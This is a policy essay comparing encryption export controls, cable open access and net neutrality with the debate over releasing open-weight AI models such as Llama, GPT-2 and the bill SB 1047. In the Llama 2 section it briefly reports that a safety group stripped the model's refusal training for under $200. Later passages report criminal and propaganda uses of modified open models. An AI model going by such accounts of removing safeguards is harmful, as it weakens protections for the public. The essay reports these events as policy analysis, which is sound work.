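Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread and that they would be able to read less, but they wanted to delay this. Their strongest argument was that most people, including many criminals and foreign officials, use whatever security comes with the products they buy. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. By requiring export licenses from a fairly small number of American firms, the government could keep strong encryption out of most of the world's everyday software, even if an enthusiast could download PGP. Each year of delay let the agencies keep reading messages they would otherwise lose, some of them about terrorism or drug smuggling. The agencies also had to keep their successes secret, so they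 could not publish their best evidence.

The National Research Council committee agreed with much of this and concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. Critics pointed to a survey by Trusted Information Systems that had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The committee looked at product literature for some of the foreign ones and found serious flaws, including a British product that accepted a one-character key. It had no reason to think that similar American products were better. But downloaded programs were less convenient than encryption built into a familiar product, and big companies were unlikely to rely on software without a reputable seller.

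The controls were weakest against the targets that mattered most. Major powers built their own encryption. Hostile states could pirate American software, and a single copy taken abroad could supply any number of users. Low use of encryption abroad was also poor evidence that the controls worked, because few Americans used it either, even though they were free to do so.

Controls on something people can copy therefore work mainly on the companies that sell and support it. They can slow casual use but do much less to stop people who are determined to get it. The timing of controls may matter more for AI models than it did for encryption. One programmer could write PGP from published mathematics, so the government had no first copy to hold back. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, so a limit imposed before any of them releases the weights could be much more effective than one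 imposed afterwards.

The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption to Americans, but limited the free download to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. The download was more convenient, so many more Americans used the weaker version. Other companies made only one version because supporting two was expensive.

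### The 1996 recommendations and the January 2000 rules

In recommendations quoted in *New US national crypto policy study released*, the committee called for the government to relax the controls gradually but keep some of them. It advised immediately making products with 56-bit DES easy to export. Tech Monitor reported that the committee also wanted the threshold to rise as technology improved, and opposed an immediate push for schemes like Clipper. This was a sensible compromise between the agencies and the software industry, but EFF's machine made the 56-bit figure look out of date two years later.

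In January 2000 the Commerce Department loosened the controls much further. Companies could now export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review, which ended the long argument over key lengths for ordinary software. People could post free source code online if they told the government where it was. Heninger's *The legacy of export grade cryptography in the 21st century* (2016) dates the loosening for mass-market and open-source software to this change. That April, the Sixth Circuit noted that most encryption software in electronic form still came under the licensing rules, with exceptions.

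It is hard to tell what the agencies lost, because any record of messages they could no longer read would be secret. They probably kept some access by other means. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) studied a common way for two computers to agree on a key. Many systems used the same few 1,024-bit numbers for this, so one very large calculation on a single number could break many connections. The researchers estimated that a government could afford the calculation, and that doing it for one popular number would let it read traffic to 66 per cent of the servers running a common type of virtual private network, an encrypted link into an organisation's systems. Leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having done this, but that is an inference, and it does not measure what the NSA could no longer read after 2000.

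### FREAK and Logjam

The export rules created a security weakness that came to light fifteen years later. In the 1990s the designers of SSL and TLS, the systems that secure web traffic, added deliberately weak "export-grade" modes to comply with the law. These modes limited certain keys to 512 bits. Keys of this type must be much longer than 128 bits to be secure, because attackers can break them with mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility. Researchers first broke a 512-bit one in 1999. After the rules changed, browsers stopped requesting the weak modes but kept the old code for handling them, and many servers still accepted them.

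Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found the FREAK attack and describe it in *A Messy State of the Union* (2017). An attacker between a browser and a website asked the site for a weak, export-grade key and passed it to the browser. The browser had asked for strong encryption, but a bug made it accept the key anyway. The attacker could break the key in hours using rented computers. Many servers reused the same key for days, so the attacker still had time to impersonate the site.

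Logjam exploited a flaw in the TLS protocol itself. Adrian and colleagues spent about a week on calculations for each of the two most common 512-bit numbers, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Their figures for Logjam, and those of Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) for FREAK, both come from scans in March 2015:

| Servers using encrypted web connections | Open to FREAK | Open to Logjam |
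|---|---|---|
| Those among the million most popular sites | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Those with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% (4.9% accepted export-grade keys) |
| All | 26.3% | Not given |

The 36.7 per cent figure overstates the number of separate careless organisations, because most of these servers seemed to belong to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which host pages for other companies (Green, 2015, *Attack of the week*). As the networks fixed their systems, the figure fell to 6.5 per cent within days. The websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those still accepting the weak keys a week after the announcement.

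The percentages measure how many servers were open to attack, not whether criminals used either method. Engineers share the blame, because they had fifteen years to delete the old code. But the weak modes existed only because of the export rules, and by 2015 they endangered Americans as much as anyone else.

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, which limits what this history can show about AI. PGP makes a smuggler harder to catch, but it makes most other users safer from thieves and eavesdroppers. If a model could give real help in making a pathogen, one person with a copy might kill people who had never used it. A control that reached most users and missed a few determined ones was tolerable for encryption, but it could fail completely to prevent such an attack. The encryption dispute is more relevant to models that find software flaws, which help defenders as well as attackers.

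## Access to cable lines and network neutrality, 1996–2025

The encryption dispute was about whether the government could stop people from publishing. In the broadband dispute, small internet providers and consumer groups wanted the government to make cable companies open their lines to competing internet providers. They lost, and many of them then sought a more modest rule called network neutrality, which would bar internet providers from blocking, slowing or favouring traffic based on its source or content.

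### What the 1996 Act required

Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to bring competition to local telephone service, which was still a monopoly in most places. Few newcomers could afford to run a second set of wires to every house, so the Act required the existing local companies to connect calls with rival networks, let rivals install equipment in their exchanges, and lease out parts of their networks, including the copper line into a customer's home. A newcomer could lease only that line and use its own switches, or lease every part of the network.

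Whether leasing was worthwhile depended on the price. The FCC told state regulators to base the price on what an efficient network would cost to build with current technology. The local companies objected that this ignored what they had actually spent, but the Supreme Court upheld the method in 2002.

Telephone companies also had to share their lines with rivals selling DSL, a fast internet service over ordinary copper wire. Cable companies had no such duty. They had developed under television law, with franchises from towns and counties, and regulators had never treated them as common carriers. *The End of End-to-End* (Lemley and Lessig, 2001) calls the difference a "historical accident".

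The Act also wrote into law the FCC's old distinction between basic and enhanced services, renaming them telecommunications services and information services. Of the two, only providers of telecommunications services are common carriers. Cable internet seemed to be a mixture of the two, and lawyers argued for the next 29 years about which it was.

### AT&T, Portland and Brand X

AT&T no longer owned local telephone companies and wanted its own lines into American homes. In 1998 it agreed to buy Tele-Communications, Inc. (TCI), one of the largest cable companies. TCI's customers got the internet through a single provider, @Home. They could visit any website and could sign up with another provider, but they then had to pay for both, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *AT&T Corp. v. City of Portland* (2000).

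TCI needed local governments to approve the transfer of its franchises to AT&T. In December 1998 Portland and its county agreed on condition that AT&T let rival internet providers use the cable lines on equal terms, a requirement known as open access. Oregon's internet providers had asked for this, as had U.S. West, the local telephone company, which had to share its own lines and wanted "a level playing field". AT&T refused and sued. The FCC approved the purchase without an access condition, reasoning that other kinds of fast internet were on the way.

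A district judge upheld Portland's condition in June 1999, and the Ninth Circuit struck it down a year later. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which saw the first ruling as a triumph for local authority, called the appeal court's reasoning unexpected. The judges decided that internet access was too interactive to count as cable television, so Portland's franchise powers did not cover it. They considered the connection between the customer and the internet a telecommunications service, which federal law stopped towns from regulating through a franchise. But telecommunications services are common carriage, so AT&T had won on a theory that could have forced it to open its lines everywhere.

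The FCC removed that risk in March 2002 by declaring, in a three-to-one vote, that cable internet was an information service with no separate telecommunications service inside it. *Appropriate Regulatory Treatment for Broadband Access to the Internet Over Cable Facilities* (2002), a notice issued with the ruling, asked whether the FCC should require access for rival providers anyway. The FCC also proposed to waive the common-carrier rules wherever a court still applied them to cable, so its preference against requiring access was fairly clear.

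Brand X, a small Californian internet provider, challenged the ruling and won in the Ninth Circuit. The U.S. Supreme Court then ruled 6–3 for the FCC in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared* (2005), the majority thought the line and the internet service were parts of one product, like the components of a car. They rejected a comparison with pizza and pizza delivery, which remain two things even though a shop sells them together.

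The majority held that the Act was ambiguous and that courts should accept an expert agency's reasonable choice. It did not say that the FCC's reading was the best one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Reinstates FCC's Decision Classifying Cable Modem Service* (2005) reports that Justice Scalia thought the FCC had simply misread the law. Because the ruling rested on deference, a later FCC was free to choose the opposite reading, and it did so.

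The FCC soon extended the same treatment to telephone companies. Technology Liberation Front's *A Look Back at Lessig and Lemley* (2007) notes that the agency had by then abandoned line sharing for DSL as well. Dial-up providers could still use ordinary telephone lines, but independent companies no longer had a general right to sell fast internet over another company's wires.

### AOL changes sides

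AOL was the country's largest internet provider, and its customers mostly dialled in over telephone lines. It could lose those customers if cable replaced telephone lines and stayed closed to other internet providers. According to a critic quoted in InternetNews' *Groups Quick to Condemn AOL-Time Warner Deal*, groups backed by AOL spent about a year pressing states and towns for access rules. On 10 January 2000, AOL announced a merger with Time Warner, whose cable systems served about 20 per cent of American cable households. Within about a month, AOL had stopped lobbying for open access.

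AOL's position had perhaps begun to shift before that. In InternetNews' *AOL Adjusts Open Access Efforts*, an opponent of access rules recalled that AOL's chief executive, Steve Case, had told investors the previous November that negotiated deals were the way to get access to cable networks. Consumers Union's *Consumer Groups Challenge AOL and AT&T's Open Access Promises* (2000) compared AOL's and AT&T's official filings in the United States and abroad, and concluded that both had reversed their positions on open access once they planned to buy cable companies.

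AOL and Time Warner promised Congress that they would set no fixed limit on the number of rival providers, but according to Lemley and Lessig, the companies refused to make the promise binding. The Federal Trade Commission, the antitrust regulator, approved the merger on condition that the new company open its cable system to competitors and not interfere with their traffic. AOL had once wanted the government to impose the same duty on other companies.

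The company clearly changed its position to suit what it owned, but that is not evidence against open access. Lemley and Lessig, who had no cable business at stake, made the same argument for open access to the FCC a month before the merger and in print a year after it.

### End-to-end design and Wu's alternative

Lemley and Lessig started from an engineering principle called end-to-end design, which holds that the network should do little more than move data while the computers at its edges run the applications. Someone with a new idea can then offer it to every user without the network owner's permission. Email began this way, as a by-product that early users added for themselves.

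They feared that cable companies would take this freedom away by choosing each customer's internet provider. Some six thousand internet providers competed in the country, but a single in-house provider could decide which applications to allow. Cable companies also had a motive to discriminate, because video over the internet competed with television. AT&T's Daniel Somers, asked whether customers could stream video from competitors, reportedly said the company had not spent $56 billion on cable "to have the blood sucked out of our vein".

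The legal scholar James Speta had argued that this fear made little economic sense. He reasoned that customers value a line more when it carries everything they want, so even a monopolist should welcome other companies' services. Lemley and Lessig replied that a cable company could welcome every website and still want only one internet provider, whose monopoly profits it would share; AT&T was already behaving this way.

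They also opposed waiting to see what happened. If independent providers went out of business, a later access rule would not bring them back, and nobody would complain about inventions that never appeared. They admitted they could not measure this loss. Their warning is therefore hard to disprove, which is both a weakness and a reason for caution.

Wu (2003), in *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination*, accepted the aim of open access but doubted the remedy. Letting rival internet providers use a line does not stop its owner from restricting what customers do on it. Open access might also hinder improvements to calls and video. The internet's basic protocols treat all data alike, but a short delay that doesn't harm an email can ruin a conversation. Fixing that may require the line's owner and the internet provider to work closely together, and open access would tend to separate them.

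Wu preferred to regulate discrimination directly, and had surveyed how common it was among the ten largest cable operators and six large DSL companies in 2002. Four of the cable operators and none of the DSL companies restricted home networks. AT&T's cable arm warned that connecting extra computers without permission was "theft of service" that could bring criminal penalties. All ten cable operators and two of the DSL companies banned commercial use of a home connection, and one cable operator banned Wi-Fi equipment. Despite Somers's remark, Wu found no cable operator that barred streaming video, and he thought many of the restrictions were clumsy attempts to control congestion or charge heavy users more.

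His model law opens with Judge Bazelon's Hush-A-Phone test, which allows uses that benefit the customer without harming the public. Internet providers could restrict use only for listed reasons, such as protecting the network or stopping one customer from interfering with another. A provider worried about online games could limit each customer's data use or charge more for a faster connection, but it could not block the games and sell permission to play them.

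### The case for leaving cable alone

The cable companies argued mainly that they had rebuilt their networks at their own risk, and that if the government then let competitors in on regulated terms, they would bear any losses but have to share the profits. The libertarian Cato Institute called access rules a "regulatory shortcut" for businesses that wanted to benefit from other people's spending. Robert Sachs, head of the cable industry's association, told TVWeek that competition from DSL and satellite was vigorous enough to justify "regulatory restraint".

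Fulmer (2006), in *When Discrimination Is Good*, applied the argument to network neutrality. He predicted that providers would not improve the capacity of their networks unless they could discriminate by content and charge internet video companies that competed with their own television services.

Yoo (2004) argued in *A Comment on the End-to-End Debate* that if every network must treat traffic the same way, networks can compete only on price and size, which favours the largest. A smaller network might survive if it could specialise, say in fast connections for games or secure ones for banks. This is a good objection to strict neutrality in a market with several networks, but a weaker one where a household can choose between two at most.

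Cable companies also had a technical reason to manage traffic. Neighbours share a cable line's capacity, so a few heavy users can slow everyone else down, and the equipment of 2002 mostly could not limit individual customers.

Telephone companies had to share their lines with competitors and cable companies did not, which allowed a rough test of the investment argument. According to Next TV's *Cable's HSD Market Share Hit 57%*, cable grew from 7.1 million high-speed lines to 9.2 million in the first half of 2002, while telephone companies grew from 3.9 million to 5.1 million. Both grew by about 30 per cent, so the duty to share had not stopped DSL from growing. However, six months is a short period, and the figures count subscriptions, not investment.

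### Twenty years of neutrality rules

Madison River, a telephone company based in North Carolina, blocked its DSL customers from using Vonage, an internet calling service that competed with its own phone service. In March 2005 it paid $15,000 to settle with the FCC and agreed to stop blocking Vonage. The FCC could act quickly because telephone companies were still common carriers for DSL, a status they lost later that year.

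In 2007 users found that the cable company Comcast was interfering with BitTorrent, a program for sharing large files. Comcast's equipment sent each computer a forged message that the other had ended the connection. The Associated Press confirmed the interference by trying to share a copy of the King James Bible. Comcast said it was managing congestion. BitTorrent did use a lot of capacity, but people also used it to share video that competed with cable television.

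The FCC ordered Comcast to stop in 2008. Comcast had already agreed to change its method, and by the end of that year it was briefly slowing the heaviest users at busy times, whatever program they were running. This was close to what Wu had recommended, and it showed that Comcast could control congestion without singling out an application.

| FCC decision | Rule for internet providers | What the courts did |
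|---|---|---|
| 2008 order against Comcast | Stop interfering with BitTorrent | D.C. Circuit overturned it in 2010 |
| 2010 order | No blocking; no unreasonable discrimination on fixed lines | D.C. Circuit struck down both in 2014 |
| 2015 order | Common-carrier status; no blocking, slowing or paid priority | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 repeal | Information service again; providers need only disclose their practices | D.C. Circuit upheld most of it in 2019 |
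| 2024 order | Much the same as 2015 | Sixth Circuit suspended it, then struck it down in January 2025 |

Most of these cases were about the FCC's powers, so the judges did not have to decide whether neutrality was good policy. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit accepted that internet providers had incentives to discriminate. But it ruled that the FCC could not impose a common carrier's duties on them, because the FCC still classified their product as an information service, which meant they were not common carriers. In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. It also waived price regulation and line sharing, so even the strictest neutrality rules did not revive open access.

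The D.C. Circuit then upheld opposite classifications of internet service in 2016 and 2019, deferring to the FCC each time as Brand X allowed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges had to find the best reading of the Act themselves. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit held that internet providers offer an information service, so the FCC could not treat them as common carriers. The FCC's 2024 rules had never taken effect.

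This record casts doubt on Kyle Harrison's claim, in his comparison of AI with the open internet, that network neutrality restrained the providers. When he published the comparison in November 2023, the United States had been without federal neutrality rules for more than five years. Cable companies, which had already won the fight over open access, later won the fight over neutrality as well.

### The law in the United States and Europe

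The Sixth Circuit's ruling left no federal ban on blocking, slowing or paid priority. Providers must still disclose how they manage traffic, and the FTC can act against those that deceive customers. States can go further, because in 2019 the D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's attempt to forbid all state neutrality laws. California's law, which the state has enforced since 2021, bans blocking, slowing and paid priority. It also bars providers from accepting payment to exempt selected services from a customer's data limit, a practice called zero-rating.

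The federal retreat has also let states regulate prices. New York requires large internet providers to offer poor households a basic plan for about $15 a month. In 2024 the Second Circuit upheld that law, partly because the FCC had given up common-carrier power over broadband.

Since April 2016, the European Union's Open Internet Regulation has required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. They may manage traffic for technical reasons but not commercial ones, and may block or slow particular services only to obey the law, protect security or deal with exceptional congestion. "Specialised services" that need guaranteed quality are legal if they do not degrade ordinary internet access. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that zero-rating selected applications breaks the rule on equal treatment.

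### Investment, prices and blocking

Both sides in the American debate used the providers' accounts to measure investment and got opposite answers. Ajit Pai, the FCC chairman who led the 2017 repeal, cited the economist Hal Singer's calculation that the 12 largest providers had cut domestic broadband spending by 5.6 per cent between 2014 and 2016. Free Press, an advocacy group that supported the rules, compared the two years after the 2015 vote with the two years before and found spending 5 per cent higher. Singer had reasonably left out items such as AT&T's spending in Mexico and the phones that Sprint leased to customers. But neither total isolates the effect of the rules, because spending also changed for other reasons. AT&T, for example, had announced before the vote that it would spend less in 2015 because it was finishing a large upgrade.

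Spending did not surge after the repeal. The trade association USTelecom counted about $80 billion in 2018, the year the repeal took effect, and about $78 billion in 2019. It counted more than $100 billion in 2022, but by then the pandemic had raised demand and companies were building fibre and 5G networks.

Academic studies disagree as well. Christopher Hooton, formerly chief economist of a trade group for internet companies, found in *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate* (2020) that changes in the American rules had no effect on telecom investment. In *Net Neutrality and High-Speed Broadband Networks* (2022), Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues compared developed countries from 2003 to 2019 and estimated that neutrality rules cut investment in fibre by more than a fifth. This is the best evidence for the cable companies' side. But countries adopted very different rules, often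 while changing other telecom policies, and an international average is a poor guide to what happened in the United States.

Fulmer's stronger prediction, that capacity would not improve, was wrong. In 2006 the FCC counted a connection of 200 kilobits a second as high-speed. It raised its standard for broadband downloads to 25 megabits a second in 2015 and 100 in 2024, roughly in step with what providers sold. Streaming video gave people a reason to buy faster connections, and providers made money selling them.

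There is less evidence on prices, and most of it concerns zero-rating, the practice of exempting some services from customers' data limits. When California began enforcing its net neutrality law in 2021, AT&T stopped letting companies pay for these exemptions, so some people lost free data. But a 2019 report by the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works found that mobile data prices had risen slightly in European markets where providers offered zero-rating and fallen in those where they did not. Other differences between those markets could explain this result.

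Supporters of neutrality had warned that repeal would let providers sell websites in bundles, like cable channels. American providers have not done so. State laws and bad publicity may have deterred them, but Speta's argument also explains it, since customers pay more for a connection that reaches everything.

Mobile companies did discriminate, both with and without federal rules. In 2012, while the 2010 order was in force, AT&T allowed Apple's FaceTime video calls over its mobile network only for customers on certain plans. In 2015, under the FCC's strictest rules ever, T-Mobile began reducing the quality of most streaming video, though customers could turn this off. Researchers led by David Choffnes at Northeastern University collected hundreds of thousands of tests from phone users in 2018 and early 2019. They found that most of the big American mobile companies slowed video at all hours,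 including when congestion was unlikely.

Lemley and Lessig were half right. Most of the independent internet providers they wanted to protect disappeared as customers left dial-up, and many American households now choose between one cable company and one telephone company. But new applications still reached people after that competition was lost. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007, both over lines whose owners sold television and had no duty to share those lines with rival providers. Other applications may have failed because a network owner could have blocked them, but nobody has found a way to count those.

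## Meta's Llama models and the first charge of regulatory capture, 2023–2024

Cable companies defended their closed lines by citing investment and congestion, while AI developers who kept their models closed argued that publishing them could endanger the public. OpenAI made this argument in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, and published only a much smaller version. The company feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam.

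*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains the plan, which OpenAI called staged release. The company would publish larger versions of the model one at a time and study the risks and benefits between releases. It also shared the model with outside researchers and warned that their findings, or malicious use of a smaller version, could change the plan.

OpenAI published the full model that November. According to Synced (2019), the company had learned in nine months that people found the text convincing, that detection was hard, and that fine-tuning could adapt the model for misuse, but it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat and that determined groups could build their own version. Two graduate students at Brown University had already done so in August with about $50,000 of computing, so the last months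 of delay probably gave little protection.

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he liked the gradual release of GPT-2 but doubted it deserved so much fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the field needed practice before it had to handle more dangerous research, which is a better defence of the gradual release than anything known about the model itself.

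### The Llama leak and Llama 2

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered it to researchers who applied. Within days someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan and the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 6 June (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They were worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed the risks and what it was doing to prevent abuse. They also complained that LLaMA would write a note from a supposed son begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The comparison was slightly unfair, because ChatGPT was a finished product, while LLaMA was a research model that Meta had not trained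 to refuse such requests.

Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same Senate subcommittee that he supported a new agency to regulate AI. Now the subcommittee's two leading members were questioning the company behind the best-known open alternative. Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI. But Altman had asked Congress not to burden small companies and open-source developers.

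Meta responded by opening up further. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and the license prohibited anyone from using the model's outputs to improve a rival language model. Meta had trained the chat versions to refuse dangerous requests, but within months Palisade Research, a safety group, removed that training from one of them for less than $200. In a small staged release, Meta also held back a version with 34 billion weights because it had not had time to test it properly.

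### The accusations of autumn 2023

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the computing used in training is six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

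6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

That is less than 1 per cent of the threshold. A developer above the threshold had to report its training plans, its safety test results and how it protected its weights, but did not need a licence and could still publish the model.

The same day, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reported that he accused them of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", which lobbyists then used to argue for damaging laws. He mainly opposed licensing, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he still favoured "thoughtful regulation". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting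 regulatory capture.

Ng was right that large companies had a reason to worry. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers, who were improving LLaMA quickly and cheaply. But the memo was one employee's opinion, and it is evidence of a motive for lobbying, not of a plan to frighten people.

On 31 October Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published a joint statement signed by Ng, LeCun and many others. The signatories accepted that open models carried risks but thought closed ones did too, and that public scrutiny made technology safer. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. A few days later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a group of investors, founders and researchers wrote to Biden. They objected that the order defined powerful models too broadly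 and would burden small companies. The definition covered models with as few as tens of billions of weights, so officials could later have extended the reporting duty to much smaller models. Andreessen Horowitz also had money at stake, and that December it led an investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models.

### How the accused and the safety researchers replied

Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with LeCun and that his company was not seeking regulatory capture. He thought governments should start discussing how to control superhuman AI before anyone built it. Altman answered that regulation should apply only above a high level of capability and should exempt start-ups and most open models. Such a rule would have spared most of OpenAI's competitors in 2023, though it could still have stopped an open developer from catching up.

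Business Insider (2023) described the dispute as a public argument among some of the biggest figures in AI, and several of them had no model to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had signed a statement on extinction risk that May. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published a month before Ng's interview, that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. They suggested other ways to get many of the same benefits, such as giving outside researchers access.

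Ng's theory is also a poor fit for some of the largest companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Some companies may still have exploited the fear of extinction, but it did not begin as a lobbying campaign.

### The NTIA's advice to monitor open models

Biden's order also asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecom policy, handled the request. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

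The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk. It found that they benefit research and competition, and also privacy, since users can run them without sending their data to anyone. It also took the risks seriously, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but thought the evidence was too thin to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them, for example by restricting access to weights.

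Because released weights can't be recalled, officials who monitored only open models would detect a dangerous capability too late. The NTIA therefore proposed also watching the leading closed models, whose abilities tend to appear in open ones later. This works only if the delay is long enough for officials to test a capability and agree on a response, and if an agency has the staff and authority to do the work. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models.

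### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By the time it passed that August, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to prepare a safety plan, test for "critical harms" before release and hire outside auditors. These harms included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

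Three provisions mattered most for open weights:

- Developers needed to be able to shut a model down, but amendments limited this to copies under their own control.
- They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.
- They remained responsible for modified versions unless someone else spent more than $10 million, and at least 3 × 10^25 operations, on fine-tuning.

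The bill therefore did not ban open release, but in practice it would have treated open and hosted developers differently. A company that hosted its model could rely on filters, monitoring and user bans to reduce the risk, while an open developer would have needed evidence that the model was safe even after somebody removed its refusals. That would have been easy for a weak model, but it might have been impossible for one that could help make a pathogen, and the bill was meant to prevent the open release of such models. The problem was the models in between, because nobody knew how much testing would satisfy a court, and a cautious legal department might have kept a harmless model closed.

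| Supported SB 1047 | Opposed it |
|---|---|
| Hinton, Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell | Ng, LeCun and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li |
| Lawrence Lessig, who had fought for open access to cable lines | Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator |
| Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| The Center for AI Safety's political arm, a sponsor of the bill | Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress |

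Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. So two of the three companies LeCun had accused of seeking capture opposed the most serious attempt to regulate them, and the third supported it only cautiously. A defender of Ng could reply that OpenAI wanted federal rules, which it might have found easier to shape. That is possible, but the charge is hard to test if supporting a bill and opposing it both count as evidence of seeking capture.

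The bill would also have exempted almost everyone who feared it. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under the threshold. Start-ups that fine-tuned it would have had no duties either. Their better argument was indirect. They depended on Meta's free models, and Meta might stop publishing them once they passed the threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He thought that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is reasonable, but acting on it would mean regulating more developers, including the small ones that the bill's opponents wanted to protect.

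### Releasing a model and deploying it

Newsom's second objection resembled one from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research company Answer.AI. In *What Policy Makers Need to Know About AI* (2024), Howard argued that the law should regulate the deployment of models but not their release. Releasing a model means publishing its weights, which by themselves only turn inputs into outputs, while deploying it means building it into a system that people use, such as a program that screens job applicants.

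This works well for most everyday harms. If a bank's AI system turns down loan applicants because of their race, they can sue the bank, which chose the system and either tested it or failed to. The developer of the underlying model may never have heard of the bank.

The distinction works badly for deliberate attacks. A terrorist who downloads a model is also deploying it, but will not comply with a deployment law, and punishment afterwards may be of little use if many people have died. Under the FCC's telephone rules, the company could at least disconnect a harmful device, but nobody can disconnect a downloaded model. The distinction is therefore a good reason not to regulate the release of ordinary models, but it doesn't settle what to do about a model that would give an attacker serious help.

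### Which predictions came true

OpenAI's fear of machine-written fake news came true several years later. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russian propaganda network called CopyCop had set up at least 200 new fake news sites. The network was running modified versions of Llama 3 on its own servers, so no AI company could monitor or ban it.

Criminals did not need open weights for ordinary crime. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two criminal chatbots and found that one ran on an open-weight Mistral model and the other on xAI's Grok, a hosted model. The senators were right that criminals would use tools like LLaMA, but keeping LLaMA closed would have prevented only part of the harm.

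In 2024 Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Time that authoritarian states would probably repurpose models like Llama. That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta replied that it had not authorised this and that one outdated model hardly mattered to China. There was no sign that the tool made much difference.

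Nobody has traced a mass-casualty attack to Llama. That is reassuring about Llama, but it is weak evidence about whether SB 1047 was needed, because the bill's supporters were worried about much more capable models.

The predictions of monopoly did no better. Ng and the investors feared that regulation would crush open source, but the rules that worried them most never took effect, so their prediction was never tested. Nolan (2026) observed in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that closed companies came to dominate the American market anyway. The cost of training and the quality of the models are more likely explanations than the law. Open models also survived, but the best ones increasingly came from China. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that before two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better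 than the best Western one.

### Meta's changes of policy, 2024–2026

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, arguing that open models would be safer as well as good for Meta. He said outsiders could find flaws in them, and governments and large institutions, with more computing power, could use the same models to keep criminals in check. The second argument is plausible for spam or hacking, where a defender can scan more messages or code than an attacker, but much less convincing for biological weapons, because computing power alone does not protect people from infection. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his commercial reasoning that, in such a competitive field, giving away any one model would not sacrifice "a massive advantage".

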